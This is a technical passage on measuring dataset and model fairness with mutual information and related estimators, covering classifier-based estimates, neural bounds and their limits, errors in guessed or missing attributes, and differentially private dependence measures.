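Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan proposed another approach in 2020, which Xi and Yu describe and extend. It turns the problem of estimating densities into one of guessing the group. To measure a violation of separation, an analyst trains one classifier to guess the group from the label, and another to guess it from the label and the prediction. The estimate is

Î(Ŷ;A|Y) = (1/N) Σ log [ ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ) ],

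where ρ is the probability that a classifier gives to person i's actual group. If the probability for a woman rises from 0.5 to 0.6 once the classifier also has the prediction, she contributes log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits. For the dependence in a dataset, the analyst compares a classifier that has the label with the plain share of each group.

Labels can be continuous, since the classifiers only take them as inputs. But the estimate depends on how good the classifiers are. Xi and Yu note that when a classifier predicts poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the data are fair or the classifier is unsuitable. A classifier that has memorised its training records can make fair data look biased, so the analyst should calculate the average on records that were not used for training.

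For continuous protected attributes, Xi and Yu use their two linear regressions instead of classifiers. The estimate is ln(σ₂/σ₁), where σ₁ is the typical error of the regression with more information and σ₂ is the typical error of the other. On the crime records, the estimate was 0.205 before reweighing, so σ₂ was 23% larger than σ₁. After reweighing, the estimate fell to 0.011, and σ₂ was 1% larger.

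However, their definition requires the less informed regression to use the label, while their formula for the calculation uses the prediction. That formula would measure I(Y;A|Ŷ), the violation of sufficiency, instead of the violation of separation. The inconsistency may be only a misprint.

When the attribute has two values, both estimates are available for the same models. The table compares them before and after the version of FairReweighing that estimates densities by counting neighbours:

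| Data (attribute) | Classifiers, before | After | Regressions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students (race) | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Crime records (race) | 0.191 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.007 |
| Artificial data (sex) | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.089 | 0.008 |

Xi and Yu take the shared downward trend as evidence that the regression measure is correct. The trend supports using the measure to compare models. But before reweighing, the regressions give values only about half as large as the classifiers' values, so it would be wrong to compare figures from the two methods.

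The artificial data also show that reweighing is less effective when the densities are estimated. The data describe 5,000 people whose jumping height depends on their height and strength. Because the data are artificial, the researchers knew the true densities. Reweighing with the true densities reduced the classifier-based violation to 0.008, half of what remained with estimated densities.

Densities become harder to estimate as attributes are added. Xi and Yu reweighed the crime records for the Black, white and Asian shares of the population together. The version that smooths the data with a kernel reduced the violation from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share, while the violation for the Asian share stayed at 0.002. The variation in crime rates that the model explained fell from 64% to 49%.

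They also prove that reweighing guarantees separation on the training data if the features are independent of the attribute among people with the same label. Under that assumption, any model that doesn't use the attribute already satisfies separation, so the proof is useful only for models that use it.

### Neural bounds

Neural estimators suit photographs, text and other data with many dimensions. The best known is MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. A network gives a score f to each pair of label and group, and training raises the right side of this inequality:

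I(Y;A) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln( average of e^f over shuffled pairs ).

Shuffled pairs combine one person's label with another's group, so they represent how the data would look if label and group were independent. The two sides are equal if each pair's score is its pointwise mutual information in nats.

The average of e^f is the weak point because a very rare pair with a high score can dominate it and still be missing from the sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that, as a result, no lower bound guaranteed from a sample of N can exceed about ln N. Suppose every real pair in the sample scores the maximum, F, and every shuffled pair scores zero. The formula then gives F. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N draws. If shuffled pairs that score F occur with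 this probability, the true average of e^f is at least e^F/N, and the bound is at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N, however high F is.

They then prove a limit for every possible method. Take any method whose result is, with 99% confidence, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the data's distribution. From N ≥ 50 records, its result will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats,

with a probability of at least 96%. The proof takes a variable with a huge number of possible values and replaces its rare values with a limited number of equally likely ones. A sample of N will probably contain none of the rare values twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same before and after the change. The altered variable has low entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a safe method must give a low figure in both cases.

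The result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper, according to which moderately sized samples are enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to an error in the theorem's proof. The proof applied a standard inequality to a variable when it needed a bound on the variable's exponential.

For 1,000 records, the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. Certifying 100 bits of mutual information would take nearly 100 trillion records. The limit matters for claims about images or learned representations, but it matters little for a dataset audit, because the mutual information between a label and sex cannot exceed 1 bit. The ordinary upward bias of the estimate is a bigger concern in an audit.

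McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The resulting estimate has no guarantee, but it can reach realistic large values. The classifier-based estimate has the same form, since it is the difference between two models' average log loss in predicting the group.

Guo and colleagues explain that several popular neural bounds are also unstable, because their variance grows exponentially with the true mutual information. InfoNCE, a more stable alternative, trains a network to pick the real pair out of K candidates, but its estimate cannot exceed log K. Guo and colleagues' estimator, FLO, removes this limit by training a second function to estimate the pointwise mutual information of each pair.

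### Missing and guessed attributes

All these methods assume that the protected attribute is correct. Many datasets don't record it, so analysts guess it from names, addresses or faces.

Random errors in guessed attributes weaken the measured dependence. Suppose software misidentifies 10% of the men and 10% of the women in the Adult table, regardless of income. The group labeled men now includes 30 women, and the group labeled women includes 60 men. The rate gap falls from 0.19 to 0.15, and mutual information falls from 0.035 to 0.021 bits. By the data-processing inequality, mutual information cannot rise here, because the guess contains no information about income beyond what the true sex contains. A low value based on guessed attributes is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

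Errors that vary with the label can make independent variables appear dependent. Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, with 100 angry faces and 400 happy ones in each group. If software mistakes 30% of the angry women for men but makes no other errors, the angry faces appear to be 130 men and 70 women. The measured mutual information between gender and expression is then 0.011 bits, although the true value is zero.

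FairFace classifies only 28% of the angry faces in AffectNet as women's. If half were really women's, FairFace would have to misidentify about 44% of the angry women as men. That is unlikely, since its gender labels are usually at least 92% accurate, but smaller errors of this kind could account for part of the association between gender and anger. An analyst who has self-reported attributes for a random subset can estimate the error rates for each label and use them to improve the counts.

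Missing values raise the same issue. If people leave the sex field blank at random, dropping their records shrinks the sample but doesn't systematically change the rates. Suppose instead that 30% of 500 men and 30% of 500 women have the High label, and half of the women with that label leave the field blank. After the analyst drops those records, the women's rate is 18% and the mutual information is 0.015 bits. Treating "missing" as a third group raises the mutual information to 0.155 bits, because everyone in that group has the High label. The higher figure is evidence that the blanks are not random, but it doesn't measure sex bias.

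### Measuring bias in private databases

Sometimes the attributes are recorded but the analyst is not allowed to see them. Differential privacy lets the owner of a database publish statistics while limiting what they reveal about any individual. A method satisfies it with privacy budget ε if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The usual technique is to add random noise, and more is needed when a single record can change the statistic more or when the budget is smaller.

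Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, adapted measures of dataset bias to this setting. They write each fairness criterion for a database as a conditional independence,

A ⊥ Y | X,

where X is a legitimate factor, which can be left out. For Adult, their criteria include independence of income from sex, and independence of income from sex among people who work the same hours. A measure should be zero only if every criterion holds, should never fall when someone adds a criterion, and should remain accurate after the noise.

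Mutual information has the first two properties, but they consider it unsuitable because it lacks the third. In a database of n people, one record can change it by on the order of (log n)/n. For example, a person who is the only member of a group and the only one with a certain label contributes (ln n)/n nats. When dependence is weak, noise large enough to hide such a person can be much larger than the true mutual information.

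Their substitute uses the total variation distance between the actual shares of the cells and the shares expected under independence:

U = 2 × TV².

By Pinsker's inequality, U is never higher than the mutual information in nats. Replacing one record changes the distance by at most 3/n, with at most 1/n each from the cells, the group totals and the label totals. Because U is twice the squared distance, it changes by at most 12/n, or 16/n with a legitimate factor. The method adds noise with an average size of 16/(nε) for each criterion.

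In the Adult table, every cell differs from its expected count by 38 of the 900 people, so TV is 0.084 and U is 0.014, compared with a mutual information of 0.0245 nats. On the full dataset of 48,843 records, with ε = 1, the noise averages only 0.0003.

The advantage over mutual information is smaller than the formulas imply. The largest samples in the study had 100,000 records, and ln 100,000 is about 11.5, which is less than 16. At such sizes, the constants in the formulas matter as much as the logarithm.

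U is also even less sensitive to small groups than mutual information is. For a yes-or-no label and two groups, U equals 8p²(1−p)²d², where p is one group's share of the data and d is the difference between the groups' rates. In the earlier dataset, half of the majority has the favourable label but nobody in the 1% minority does. U is 0.0002 for that dataset, while mutual information is 0.007 nats. In a database the size of Adult, the noise would completely hide the minority's exclusion.

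Vologdin and colleagues compared U with mutual information for several criteria on each of five datasets. Within a dataset, the two measures ranked the criteria in nearly the same order, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.92. They did not agree across datasets. For example, a mutual information of 0.09 corresponded to different values of U in COMPAS and in a set of health records.

They also defined two measures based on individual records. One estimates how many records someone would have to add or remove to satisfy the criterion. The other adds up the deviations from independence for the 500 records with the largest ones. The results for Adult were:

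| Criterion | U | Records to change | Largest 500 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income independent of sex | 0.015 | 4,574 | 0.175 |
| Income independent of race | 0.002 | 1,228 | 0.053 |
| Sex independent of race | 0.002 | 1,432 | 0.076 |

By all three measures, income depends more on sex than on race, although one sentence in the paper contradicts its table by stating the opposite. The table's figures are averages of ten noisy runs. A real database owner who published ten runs would use ten times the privacy budget, so users would normally have to rely on a single, noisier figure.

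Such measures can show users when published statistics may be unreliable. With ε = 1, a differentially private query on COMPAS gave a median risk score of −6.3 for one category of charge, although scores run from 1 to 10 and the true median was about 2. The measures of dependence remained usable at the same ε.

Vologdin and colleagues then tested whether an analyst could learn as much from a model. They trained random forests and neural networks on Adult under differential privacy, once to predict income and once to predict sex, and measured the gaps in the predictions:

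| Model | Accuracy for income | Gap between sexes in predicted income | Gap between races in predicted sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 10 trees | 78.9% | 0.058 | 0.213 |
| Random forest, 200 trees | 77.9% | 0.032 | 0.188 |
| Neural network, 1 hidden layer | 84.2% | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| Neural network, 3 hidden layers | 82.4% | 0.225 | 0.231 |

The gap in predicted income was up to seven times as wide for one model as for another. Every model had a wider gap for race and sex than for sex and income, while the dataset measures ranked the two pairs in the opposite order. The researchers conclude that measuring the data directly is more stable than testing models and complements it.

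The instability is real, but the comparison partly reflects how the gaps are calculated. The random forests barely exceeded the 76% accuracy of always predicting Low, so they had learned little about income and made few High predictions that could be distributed unequally. The racial gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of five groups, some small, while U gives small groups little weight. Even in the labels, the largest racial gap in income is 0.15, close to the 0.19 gap between the sexes, yet U is about seven times as high for sex as for race.
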